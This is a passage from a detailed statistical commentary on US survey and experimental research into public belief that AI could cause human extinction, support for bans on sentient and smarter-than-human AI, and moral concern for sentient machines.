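The same correction would reduce extinction belief to about 44%. This is only a guess, because the team did not include a reversed statement such as "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction", and the effect may be larger for questions that people have never considered. The team did not include a reversed version of the sentience ban either.

### How far the two groups overlap

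If everyone had an opinion on both statements, between 17.4% and 47.9% of people held both views. Since 69.5% supported the sentience ban, 30.5% did not. Even if all of that 30.5% held the extinction belief, the other 17.4% who held it must have supported the ban. The upper limit is 47.9% because only that many people held the extinction belief.

| | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if the two views were unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
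|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction belief and support for the ban | 17.4% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Support for the ban only | 52.1% | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Extinction belief only | 30.5% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 15.9% | 30.5% |

The middle column is the product of the two shares, 0.479 × 0.695. An overlap above 33.3% would mean that people who expect extinction are more likely than others to support the ban.

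Even if everyone who expects extinction supported the ban, another 21.6% of respondents would support it without sharing that belief, making up 31% of its supporters. Belief in extinction therefore cannot fully explain the majority support, however strongly the two views are linked. Some of the 21.6% may fear AI for other reasons, such as harm to themselves or their country.

These limits depend on the assumption that the two percentages describe the same people, and they do not quite do so. The 47.9% leaves out everyone without an opinion on extinction, while the 69.5% leaves out everyone without an opinion on the ban. Suppose that 15% had no opinion on each statement. As shares of all respondents, extinction belief would fall to 40.7% and support for the ban to 59.1%. Several things would change:

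- At least 18.4% of all respondents would support the ban without agreeing that extinction is likely.
- Up to 15% of respondents could belong to that group because they had no opinion on extinction. Only 3.4% would have to support the ban and actually reject the extinction statement.
- The minimum overlap would disappear. Since 40.7% and 59.1% add up to less than 100%, it would be possible for no one to hold both views.

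That last possibility is far-fetched, since it would require nearly every respondent to hold exactly one of the two views. Anyone with a statistics program can count the overlap in the answers that Pauketat and colleagues published, instead of relying on these limits. Bullock and colleagues used those answers to study how perceived risk relates to support for regulation.

### Support for other bans

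The supplement included questions on two bans aimed at the most capable systems. A ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans had 62.9% support, and a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI had 64.4%. Both had less support than the ban on sentient AI among the same respondents. If fear of extinction were the main reason for wanting bans, one might expect the bans on the most capable systems to have the most support.

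The comparison is imperfect because the survey did not define "artificial general intelligence", and some respondents may have hesitated over the unfamiliar term. Others may have imagined a sentient machine as more intelligent and wilful than one that was only smarter than humans.

Support for the five bans in the supplement ranged from 62.9% to 72.3%, a narrow range for such different technologies. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* suggests that support for the bans on AI-enhanced humans and hybrids might reflect a general sense that advanced AI is risky. It also mentions status quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are whether or not change would be better. Either could raise support for all five bans, including the one on sentient AI.

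Most respondents also supported milder measures. In the supplement, 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow down AI development, and 69.1% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of development after reading that technology leaders had called for one. Support for the pause was 65.9% when the question instead presented the critics' argument that AI could bring enormous social and economic benefits. Only 48.9% said AI development was too fast, and 30.0% said its pace was fine, so some people evidently support slowing it down even though they did not call it too fast.

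### Concern for the machines

The public favours banning sentient AI but also thinks sentient AIs would deserve decent treatment. In the 2023 main wave, 71.1% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 76.4% agreed that torturing them is wrong. Support was lower for more demanding commitments. While 57.5% supported welfare standards, 47.9% supported a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent, 37.7% supported legal rights, and 35.6% would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs.

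The word "sentient" may account for some of this concern. The supplement used several of the same statements without it, and agreement was usually lower: 55.7% said that robots/AIs in general deserve respect, and 26.8% supported legal rights for them. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* attributes the difference to the missing word. But the supplement also placed the statements among questions about danger, which may have reduced sympathy for the machines. Pauketat and colleagues explain that they wanted to compare a moral framing with a safety framing, so the wording and the context changed together.

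Even in the supplement, 67.9% of respondents agreed that people must make sure not to cause unnecessary suffering to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, if it develops the capacity to suffer. About half (50.4%) agreed that people must respect the personhood of such a model. But only 29.8% ranked AI welfare among the most important social issues, less than half the share who said the same of AI safety.

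People often support both a ban on sentient AI and respect for sentient machines. In the main wave, 61.5% supported the ban and 71.1% supported respect. If everyone had an opinion on both, at least 32.6% held both views. If 15% were undecided on each statement, the minimum would be about 13% of all respondents. These people oppose creating sentient AI but care how it would be treated, and some of them may want the ban for Metzinger's reason, to prevent machines from suffering.

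## The 2025 regression study: perceived risk as a predictor of support for bans

Bullock and colleagues used answers to the 2023 supplement to test whether the people who fear AI are also the people who want to ban it, which separate percentages for each statement can't show. They published the results in *Public Performance & Management Review* in 2025. People who saw more danger in AI were much more likely to support bans, and perceived danger predicted that support better than anything else in the analysis. However, the measure of danger covered more than extinction, and the measure of support covered more than the ban on sentient AI.

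### What the two indexes contain

Perceived risk is the average of a respondent's answers to four statements, and support for bans is the average of three. The answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Index | Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 | 2.03 |
| | Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 | 1.93 |
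| | Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 | 1.80 |
| | Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 | 1.75 |
| | *Average of the four* | 4.56 | 1.62 |
| Support for bans | Ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 4.66 | 1.98 |
| | Global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 4.64 | 1.94 |
| | Global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs | 4.82 | 1.91 |
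| | *Average of the three* | 4.71 | 1.63 |

The extinction statement came from the public debate of 2023. The team modelled the other three risk statements on an earlier study of how people in India saw the risks of global warming.

Only one of the four statements in the risk score is about extinction. Someone who strongly disagrees that extinction is likely (1) but agrees with all three statements about harm (6) scores 4.75, which is above average. Likewise, someone who strongly opposes the sentience ban (1) but strongly supports the other two bans (7) has a ban-support score of 5, also above average.

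A reason to average the answers is that people who agree more with one statement tend to agree more with the others. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when a set of statements ranks people consistently. It is 0.88 for perceived risk and 0.79 for bans. Together with the standard deviations, these figures imply an average correlation of about 0.66 between two risk statements and about 0.56 between support for two bans. Support for one ban is therefore a fairly good guide to support for another, but many people distinguish between them.

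Bullock and colleagues also used an index to measure support for slowing AI development. It combines support for public campaigns, support for government regulation that slows development, and reverse-scored opposition to such regulation.

### Estimating two regressions together

A linear regression predicts an outcome from several predictors, using the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Bullock and colleagues ran two regressions, one predicting support for bans and the other support for slowing development. Each respondent has an error, or residual, in both regressions, which is the difference between their actual and predicted scores.

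These residuals are related. Someone who supports bans more strongly than the regression predicts will probably also support a slowdown more strongly than predicted. The team therefore used seemingly unrelated regression, a method that the economist Arnold Zellner published in 1962. It estimates both equations together and accounts for the correlation between their residuals.

This often makes the estimates more precise, but here the coefficients are the same as in two separate regressions because the two equations have identical predictors. The method still lets researchers test whether a predictor matters more for one outcome than for the other.

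The correlation between the residuals was 0.55 when the equations included demographics and trust, and 0.37 once they also included perceived risk. So perceived risk accounts for some of the tendency of the same people to support both policies, but something outside the equations also contributes. It could be a general dislike of new technology, or a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

### Adding the predictors in stages

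The team began with age, gender, income, education, race or ethnicity, political orientation, and how often people encountered AI or stories about it. They then added trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies, and finally perceived risk. At each stage they calculated the share of variance explained, which is 0% if the regression predicts no better than guessing the average for everyone and 100% if it predicts every score exactly.

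| Predictors in the regression | Variance explained: bans | Variance explained: slowing development |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and exposure to AI | 6% | 8% |
| The same, plus trust | 20% | 28% |
| The same, plus perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

In the full regression, the standardised coefficient of perceived risk was 0.59 for bans (95% confidence interval about 0.54 to 0.64) and 0.49 for slowing development.

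The increase in explained variance from 20% to 46% depends on the order in which the team added the predictors. The simple correlation between perceived risk and support for bans is 0.64, so perceived risk would explain 0.64², or 41%, of the variance by itself. The other predictors together add only about five percentage points. Trust accounts for 14 points in the table partly because the team added it first, and people who distrust AI also tend to think it dangerous.

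### What 0.59 means in points

A coefficient of 0.59 means that a person who is one standard deviation (1.62 points) higher on perceived risk is, on average,

0.59 × 1.63 ≈ 0.96

points higher on support for bans. That is 0.96 / 1.62 ≈ 0.59 points for each point of perceived risk, the same as the coefficient, because the two standard deviations are almost equal.

Suppose two women have the same age, income, politics and so on, and trust AI and its makers equally. If one averages 3 on the four risk statements and the other averages 6, the regression predicts that the second will score about 1.8 points higher on support for bans. If the first scores 4, the middle of the scale, the second should score about 5.8, close to "agree".

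The regression's predictions for individuals are imprecise. It explains 46% of the variance, so the typical error is 1.63 × √(1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.2 points. A person with a predicted score of 5.8 could easily have an actual score of 4.6, which is barely in favor of a ban. Some people oppose bans despite seeing a high risk, or support them despite seeing little.

### Trust in AI, companies and governments

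The coefficients for trust and political orientation change a good deal once perceived risk is in the regression.

| Predictor of support for bans | Without perceived risk | With perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Conservative political orientation | 0.10 | 0.04 (not significant) |
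| Being female | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The study measures trust in AI technologies by averaging responses to four statements about chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. People who trust these systems more are less supportive of bans, though the difference is smaller among people who see equal danger in AI.

The company index covers general trust in companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its versions. Pauketat and colleagues found that only 23% of people believed AI companies put safety first. Those who trusted companies more were slightly less supportive of bans, but only because they also saw less risk. The coefficient of −0.11 is the sum of −0.16 through perceived risk and 0.05 with perceived risk held constant.

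Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly through its effect on how risky AI seems. The data are equally consistent with the reverse, in which people who come to fear AI lose confidence in the companies that build it.

Trust in government has a positive coefficient in the regression, but its simple correlation with support for bans is close to zero (−0.01). On the one question directly about trust in governments, the correlation is −0.20, so people who trust governments more are less likely to want bans. This is because they also tend to trust companies and AI technologies more (correlations of 0.68 and 0.62 with answers to that question), and both kinds of trust are associated with lower support. Trust in government is associated with more support for bans only among people with equal trust in companies and AI.

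The government index also measures more than trust. Two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people can think a government is powerful without trusting it. When the team kept only the direct question about trust, the index's coefficient in the full regression fell from 0.12 to 0.08, while the coefficient for perceived risk rose slightly, to 0.61. The government result may arise partly because people are more willing to support a ban if they think it could be enforced.

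### Politics, gender and other traits

Conservatives supported bans somewhat more than liberals. Adding trust to the regression left the difference about the same, but adding perceived risk, which was higher among conservatives, removed most of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reported a similar gap in an experiment, where 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in the control group supported an AI ban.

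Women's higher support is harder to explain. Trust accounts for some of it, since adding trust to the regression lowers the coefficient from 0.17 to 0.11. Adding perceived risk does not lower it further, so women supported bans more than men who were equally worried and trusting.

The coefficient for age is 0.07 with demographics alone, falls to 0.01 when trust is added, and rises to 0.08 when perceived risk is added as well. Older people trust AI less, which would explain the drop. The rise implies that, at the same level of trust, older people saw slightly less danger than younger people but were still more willing to ban AI.

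Education made no difference. Asian Americans were less supportive than every other racial or ethnic group in the demographic regression, but they and Pacific Islanders made up only 6.4% of the sample, or about 70 people. All these demographic coefficients are small.

### How much of this concerns extinction and sentience?

Bullock and colleagues give no separate result for extinction belief and the sentience ban. Their figures do reveal how closely the statements in the two indexes are related on average. There are 12 ways to pair one of the four risk statements with one of the three bans. The average covariance of these pairs, which is a correlation before scaling by the standard deviations, must equal the covariance of the two indexes:

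0.64 × 1.62 × 1.63 ≈ 1.69.

The typical standard deviation is about 1.88 for a risk statement and 1.94 for a ban, so the average correlation between a single risk statement and a single ban is roughly

1.69 / (1.88 × 1.94) ≈ 0.46.

This is lower than 0.64 because the indexes average several answers, which cancels out some of the noise in each. If extinction belief and support for the sentience ban are a typical pair, the belief alone would explain about 21% of the variation in that support, half the figure for the indexes.

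Perceived risk may be more weakly linked to support for the sentience ban than to support for the other two bans. Those two target AI smarter than humans, which is what most warnings about extinction describe, while the sentience ban also attracts people who want to spare machines from suffering. On the other hand, people who imagine a sentient machine as having a will of its own may find it especially threatening, which could strengthen the link.

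*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a separate survey with a more direct question about this. Of the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. But 31% agreed with a government ban, while 41% disagreed. So at least 28% of the public (59% minus 31%) thought such systems would be more dangerous but did not support a ban. Many of them may have preferred regulation, since 66% of the public wanted it immediately.

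### One questionnaire for both sides

The same people rated the dangers and the bans in a single sitting, so anything that affects how a person answers questionnaires in general could create a correlation between the two sets of ratings. This problem is known as common source bias.

Acquiescence is an obvious candidate, because agreeing with any of the seven statements raises one of the two scores. Suppose people differ in how much they inflate every answer, regardless of their real opinions, and that the standard deviation of this habit is half a point. It would add 0.5², or 0.25, to the covariance of the indexes and to the variance of each. Without it, the correlation would be

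(1.69 − 0.25) / √((1.62² − 0.25) × (1.63² − 0.25)) ≈ 0.60,

hardly different from 0.64. If the standard deviation were a full point, which would be a very strong habit, the correlation would still be 0.42. Acquiescence could exaggerate the link, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

A tendency to agree with every statement may help explain why perceived risk predicts support for bans better than support for a slowdown. Unlike the ban index, the slowdown index includes a reversed statement, which offsets some of the effect of this tendency.

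Careless or random answers instead weaken correlations. A standard correction for this uses Cronbach's alpha and would raise the correlation from 0.64 to 0.64 / √(0.88 × 0.79) ≈ 0.77. That is probably too high, because acquiescence also inflates alpha.

Bullock and colleagues checked for common source bias with Harman's test, which looks for a single factor behind all the answers. The strongest factor accounted for 37% of the variance, below the conventional limit of 50%. They describe this result as suggestive rather than decisive, and they say only data from an independent source can remedy the bias.

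A single factor could also reflect a general worry about AI rather than a fault in the questionnaire. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology studies, analysed answers about 16 concerns over AI and found one dominant factor that explained about half of the variance. People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others. If most people have a general level of worry about AI, the four risk statements partly measure it, and extinction may have no special role. Some people might express the same worry by agreeing that AI should be banned.

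Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire's focus on risks and safety could also have influenced respondents' answers. That would affect the correlation only if some people reacted more strongly than others.

### Cause and effect

The paper's hypotheses are causal. One is that perceived risks "increase the support" for stronger regulation, and a table lists it as supported. But the survey shows only that the two are correlated, and Bullock and colleagues say in their limitations that they could not test causation with these data.

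Someone might come to fear AI and then support a ban. Another person might dislike AI for religious or cultural reasons, support a ban, and then agree that AI is dangerous because that fits their existing view. The controls for age, politics and other traits do not distinguish these cases. They also leave out religion, even though Pauketat and colleagues had named being religious among the most consistent predictors of attitudes in the same survey.

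To test whether fear causes support, researchers need to change people's fear and measure their support. Pauketat and colleagues came close to doing this in their four Corion experiments. In the first, people who read about an autonomous Corion saw more harm in AI, by 0.28 standard deviations, but were not significantly more supportive of bans. Across all four experiments, perceived harm correlated at 0.45 to 0.58 with support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so the association also appears in new samples and with other bans.

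That result is weak evidence against a causal effect because the change in fear was too small for a fair test. If the correlation of 0.51 in that experiment were entirely causal, support for bans would have risen by about 0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.12, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of 254 people.

In the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more supportive of a complete stop to AI development and use. This is good evidence that learning about a danger from AI can increase support for a ban. But election fraud is very different from extinction, and respondents may have reacted as much out of anger at dishonest politicians as out of fear of AI.

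### Choices made after the survey

The AIMS team preregistered the survey's methods but not this analysis. Bullock and colleagues chose which answers to combine and which predictors to include after the data had been collected. For instance, they could have used the supplement's AI Caution index, which covers a partly different set of bans.

This matters little for the main result. A different selection of bans might have changed the correlation of 0.64, but it would not have eliminated a link this strong. The smaller findings depend more on such choices. Trust in government, for example, has a coefficient of only 0.08 when measured with the direct question, and other reasonable choices might have made it non-significant.

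### An analysis of the individual statements

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of just extinction belief and support for the sentience ban, although Pauketat and colleagues have made the survey answers public.

Such an analysis would start by tabulating how many people gave each combination of answers to the two statements and calculating the correlation between the answers. The analyst should do this twice, once with undecided respondents scored as 4 and once without them. If the correlation were near 0.46, the pair would be typical of the two indexes.

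The next step is a regression that predicts support for the sentience ban from extinction belief and the three statements about harm. This would show whether expecting extinction adds anything to more ordinary worries. If all four statements were equally good predictors, each correlating at 0.46 with the ban and at 0.66 with the others, each would have a coefficient of

0.46 / (1 + 3 × 0.66) ≈ 0.15.

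A coefficient near 0.15 for extinction belief would mean that the belief is one sign of worry among several. A much higher coefficient would suggest that it is particularly connected to support for the ban, and one near zero would mean that the other worries account for the whole link. With about 1,100 respondents, the margin of error would be around ±0.08, which is small enough to tell these results apart if the differences are large.

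The analysis would control for demographics and trust, as the published study did, and could add religion. Averaging each person's answers to the two opposite statements about regulation would also give a rough control for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A consistent person might answer 6 and 2, which average 4, while someone who agrees with everything might answer 6 and 6, which average 6.

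Finally, the analyst could repeat the regression for each of the other bans. If people want bans because they expect extinction, that belief should predict support for banning smarter-than-human AI at least as well as it predicts support for banning sentient AI. Question order could complicate this comparison. The codebook lists the extinction statement in the same series as the bans on smarter-than-human AI and large data centres, but lists the sentience ban in a series mostly about protecting AIs. If respondents saw the statements in those groups, answers within a group may agree more closely just because people gave them together. The dataset also contains the subservience statement, which Bullock and colleagues left out of their model.

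## Fear of AI or concern for AI: correlations and experiments

People could support a ban on sentient AI to protect humans from it or to prevent humans from harming it. Supporters with the first motive should tend to see AI as dangerous, and those with the second should tend to care how people treat AI.

### Two groups of attitudes

In their report on the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues averaged related answers into indexes and calculated the correlations between them. The indexes formed two groups, one about risk and one about morality. People who scored high on one risk index tended to score high on the other two and lower on the morality indexes.

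| Group | Index | Answers it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | AI Risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; humanity will be able to control powerful AI (reversed); AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world |
| | AI Caution | Support for global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids |
| | Perceived Threat | Robots/AIs may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations |
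| Morality | AI Treatment | Six statements about robots/AIs in general, such as that they deserve respect and that torturing them is wrong |
| | LLM Suffering | Three statements about what people would owe a large language model (LLM) that could suffer |
| | LLM Mind Perception | How far current LLMs have 14 capacities, such as having feelings and deciding their own goals |
| | Positive Emotions | Respect, admiration, compassion, awe, pride and excitement towards AIs |
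| | AI Trust | Trust in LLMs, chatbots, robots and game-playing AI |

Support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs also rose with the morality indexes and fell with the risk indexes.

A person can score high on AI Risk without expecting extinction, as with the perceived-risk score in the regression study. For example, someone who disagrees that extinction is likely (2), disagrees that humanity will be able to control powerful AI (2, reversed to 6) and agrees that AI safety is important (6) scores 4.7, on the fearful side of the midpoint.

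Bullock and colleagues calculated some of these correlations with slightly different indexes. Perceived risk correlated with support for bans at 0.64, while trust in AI technologies correlated at −0.43 with perceived risk and −0.38 with support for bans. But trust has less to do with morality than anything else in the second group, since a person can trust a chess program without caring what happens to it. Support for bans could be more weakly correlated with moral concern than with trust.

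It is also unclear how much the second group reflects morality. Someone who finds AI exciting will probably trust it, feel warmly towards it and oppose bans on it. This enthusiasm could produce much of the negative correlation between the two groups, even if fear and moral concern had little direct effect on each other.

### What the correlations suggest about motives

In the supplement, support for bans was lower among respondents who were more concerned about how people treat AI. We would expect the opposite if most supporters wanted to spare machines from suffering. The simplest explanation is that people support bans more often to protect humans than to protect AI.

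*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* similarly found that most of the public saw AI with subjective experience as more dangerous, but that opinion was divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake. Support for protecting them was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

However, the AI Caution index is a poor measure of support for the sentience ban alone. Two of its three bans concern altered humans, and worry about suffering machines gives little reason to support those two. Someone who agrees with the sentience ban for Metzinger's reasons (6) but disagrees with the other two (2 and 2) has a caution score of 3.3. This person therefore ranks as less cautious than someone with no opinion on any of the bans, who scores 4.

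The AI Treatment index has a different problem, because its statements in the supplement omit the word "sentient". A respondent might think that today's machines feel nothing and deserve no special treatment, and want a ban so that machines never become sentient. That person would score high on caution and low on treatment, and so look hostile to AI.

The 2021 survey did specify "sentient" in most of these statements. Pauketat and colleagues found that caution in that survey rose with perceived threat but did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AIs. One would expect little or no correlation if some supporters of the bans cared more than average about machines, others cared less, and the two groups roughly cancelled out.

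The missing word cannot explain two results in the supplement, though. Respondents with higher risk scores were less supportive of the bill of rights, which explicitly covers sentient AIs, and of the LLM Suffering statements, which begin by supposing that a model can suffer. These results are the best correlational evidence that fear of AI motivates support for bans more than concern for AI does.

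The result for mind perception is weaker evidence. Three of the 14 capacities in that index are upholding human values, maintaining goals that are safe for humans and being friendly with humans, while only one, seeking power, is threatening. The correlation may show only that people fear ChatGPT less if they believe it is friendly and upholds human values.

In 2021, people who said that those important to them think AIs cannot have feelings were more cautious than others. If concern about suffering drove support for bans, one might expect these people to support bans less, but they also showed more moral concern for AIs. Pauketat and colleagues could not explain either result, and they warn that measures based on a single question are often unreliable.

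A correlation also describes only the overall tendency, and it can hide a sizeable minority. Suppose that 100 people divide as follows:

| | Cares about AI welfare | Does not care |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the ban | 20 | 50 |
| Opposes the ban | 20 | 10 |

The correlation between caring and supporting the ban is

(20 × 10 − 50 × 20) / √(70 × 30 × 40 × 60) ≈ −0.36.

Yet 20 of the 70 supporters of the ban (29%) care about AI welfare and could want the ban for that reason. The correlation is negative because this concern is even more common among opponents, who might look forward to living with sentient machines.

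### Experiments on autonomy and sentience

The Corion experiments test more directly how the idea of a feeling machine affects people. Pauketat and colleagues ran four, all preregistered, with 2,702 American adults in total. The first two varied autonomy and sentience separately. The third, with 741 people, and the fourth, with 1,451, used all four combinations: autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

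Every participant also read about Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. The questions included the six statements on treatment, three on whether ideas such as fairness apply to robots/AIs, three on harm, and the three bans in the AI Caution index.

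The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's *d*. For the third and fourth experiments, these figures come from the published *F* statistics, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within them. In the third, for example, sentience had an *F* of 30.91 for moral treatment, with 737 degrees of freedom (the 741 participants minus the four groups), so

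*d* ≈ 2 × √(30.91 / 737) ≈ 0.41.

| Effect on attitudes to AI in general | Autonomy: exp. 1 | Autonomy: exp. 3 | Autonomy: exp. 4 | Sentience: exp. 2 | Sentience: exp. 3 | Sentience: exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |
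| Support for the three bans | 0.12 (n.s.) | n.s. | n.s. | 0.30 | −0.15 | n.s. |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Describing AI as sentient or as autonomous made people more concerned about how humans treat it. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience had the larger effect, but the difference is modest. When the experiments are weighted by size, sentience increased moral treatment by about 0.32 standard deviations and autonomy by about 0.25. The first two experiments alone suggest the opposite ranking.

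Concern was lowest when Corion had neither capacity. In the fourth experiment, adding the second capacity made less difference than adding the first, possibly because people need only one reason to think that a machine deserves consideration.

Sentience exceeded autonomy more clearly in its effect on how much mind people saw in Corion (2.14 in the second experiment, against 1.47 for autonomy in the first). The researchers also averaged the effects on all outcomes and got 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. The questions about Corion's mind raised both averages, as the effects on concern, perceived harm and bans were much smaller.

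Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so only in the second experiment. Autonomy never significantly affected support for bans. Sentience increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Weighted by sample size, these three effects average almost exactly zero.

In the third and fourth experiments, the sentient Corion aroused more moral concern but no more support for bans, which counts against the idea that concern for machines commonly leads people to support bans. However, the story describes Corion's pleasure in a cool breeze in much more detail than any suffering. A story about a machine in constant distress would better test Metzinger's argument.

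### Hearing "sentient" as "with a will of its own"

The difference between the second experiment and the later ones may explain why sentience sometimes seems threatening. The second experiment described Corion's feelings but not whether it could act independently. Participants who read about the sentient Corion still rated it as much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), and they also saw more harm in AI.

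In the third and fourth experiments, everyone learned whether Corion was autonomous. Sentience still made it seem more autonomous, but the effect was far smaller, explaining 4% to 5% of the variation that remained after accounting for the autonomy description. Sentience also no longer increased perceived harm, as one would expect if people had feared the sentient Corion mainly because they assumed it was autonomous. Exploratory analyses of the fourth experiment also suggest that sentience increases perceived harm by making an AI seem more autonomous.

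The supplement's ratings of real systems fit this explanation. Pauketat and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which sorts answers into groups that tend to rise and fall together, on ratings of the 14 capacities of LLMs. Seeking power was in the same group as having one's own motivations and deciding one's own goals. Its loading, a measure of how closely an answer follows a group, was 0.86 in that group and 0.02 in the group for feelings and emotions. People apparently associate seeking power with having independent goals, and hardly at all with having feelings.

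AIMS respondents are in a similar position to participants in the second experiment, because the definition of sentience they read leaves open whether a sentient machine could act on its own. Pilot participants ranked free will among the signs of sentience, so some respondents probably interpret "a ban on sentience" as "a ban on machines with a will of their own". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* makes the related point that seeing an entity as sentient can also make it seem more able to do harm.

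If this were the whole explanation for support for bans, describing Corion as autonomous should have increased that support even more. That description raised Corion's perceived autonomy by 63 points out of 100, compared with 37 for the sentience description, yet support for bans did not change significantly. The fourth experiment was large enough to make anything beyond a small effect unlikely, because its margin of error was about

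1.96 × 2 / √1,451 ≈ 0.10

standard deviations. The assumption that sentient machines have wills of their own therefore explains perceived harm better than support for bans.

The choice of bans may partly explain this result. None of the three in the index would stop a company from building an autonomous office assistant that feels nothing, so participants alarmed by such an assistant had no ban to support that would prevent it. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, a policy that would have affected the robot.

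Another explanation, the researchers suggest, is that reading about one AI's capacities may do little to change people's views on policy. A paragraph about an office assistant is a weak reason to change one's mind about a worldwide ban. People may also already have settled views about such bans, based on films, news or religion.

The reduction in support for bans caused by sentience in the third experiment is harder to explain. Pauketat and colleagues mention two possible reasons, the change in news coverage after ChatGPT's release and the labels that told participants which facts concerned autonomy and which concerned sentience. They removed the labels from the fourth experiment, and the reduction disappeared. The effect in the third experiment was small and only just significant (*p* = 0.037), so chance is also a plausible explanation.

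All participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users see less danger in AI than a nationally representative panel does. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the versions of the story, but a more fearful public might react more strongly to them.

### Messages about extinction

None of the Corion stories mentioned extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British.

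Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group saw only stories about AI's existential risks, another only its immediate harms, and the third only its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi kept the writing consistent by having ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*.

The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Reading five headlines can therefore make people somewhat more worried about extinction, at least for a few minutes.

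The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction stories distracted participants from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, the stories lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found a slight increase, small enough to be due to chance. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

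The first two experiments included questions about a petition for responsible AI, and the second asked about support for AI policies, but the article concentrates on ratings of risk. Any effect on support for a sentience ban would probably be small. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the extinction stories moved them by 0.28 / 1.2 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations. In the supplement, the typical correlation between a risk statement and a ban was about 0.46. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, support for a ban would rise by only

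0.23 × 0.46 ≈ 0.11

standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

A longer discussion may have more influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk, debate and question session at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it.

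These people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so some of them may have given the answer they thought was expected. The survey also provides little evidence on whether a higher estimate changes policy views. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, about three people, but it was already too high to rise much further.

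Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. The researchers, whose organisations want to increase public engagement with AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people. They attribute the failure to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and seeing no connection between the warnings and their own lives. They say concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health.

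This fits the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi found for immediate harms. But an AI does not need feelings to take someone's job or spread misinformation, so a campaign about such harms might increase support for regulation without giving people any particular reason to ban sentient AI. The earlier experiments on deceptive election campaigning suggest this, since participants became more supportive of stopping AI development altogether after reading about a harm unrelated to sentience.

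### Does fear of AI reduce moral concern for it?

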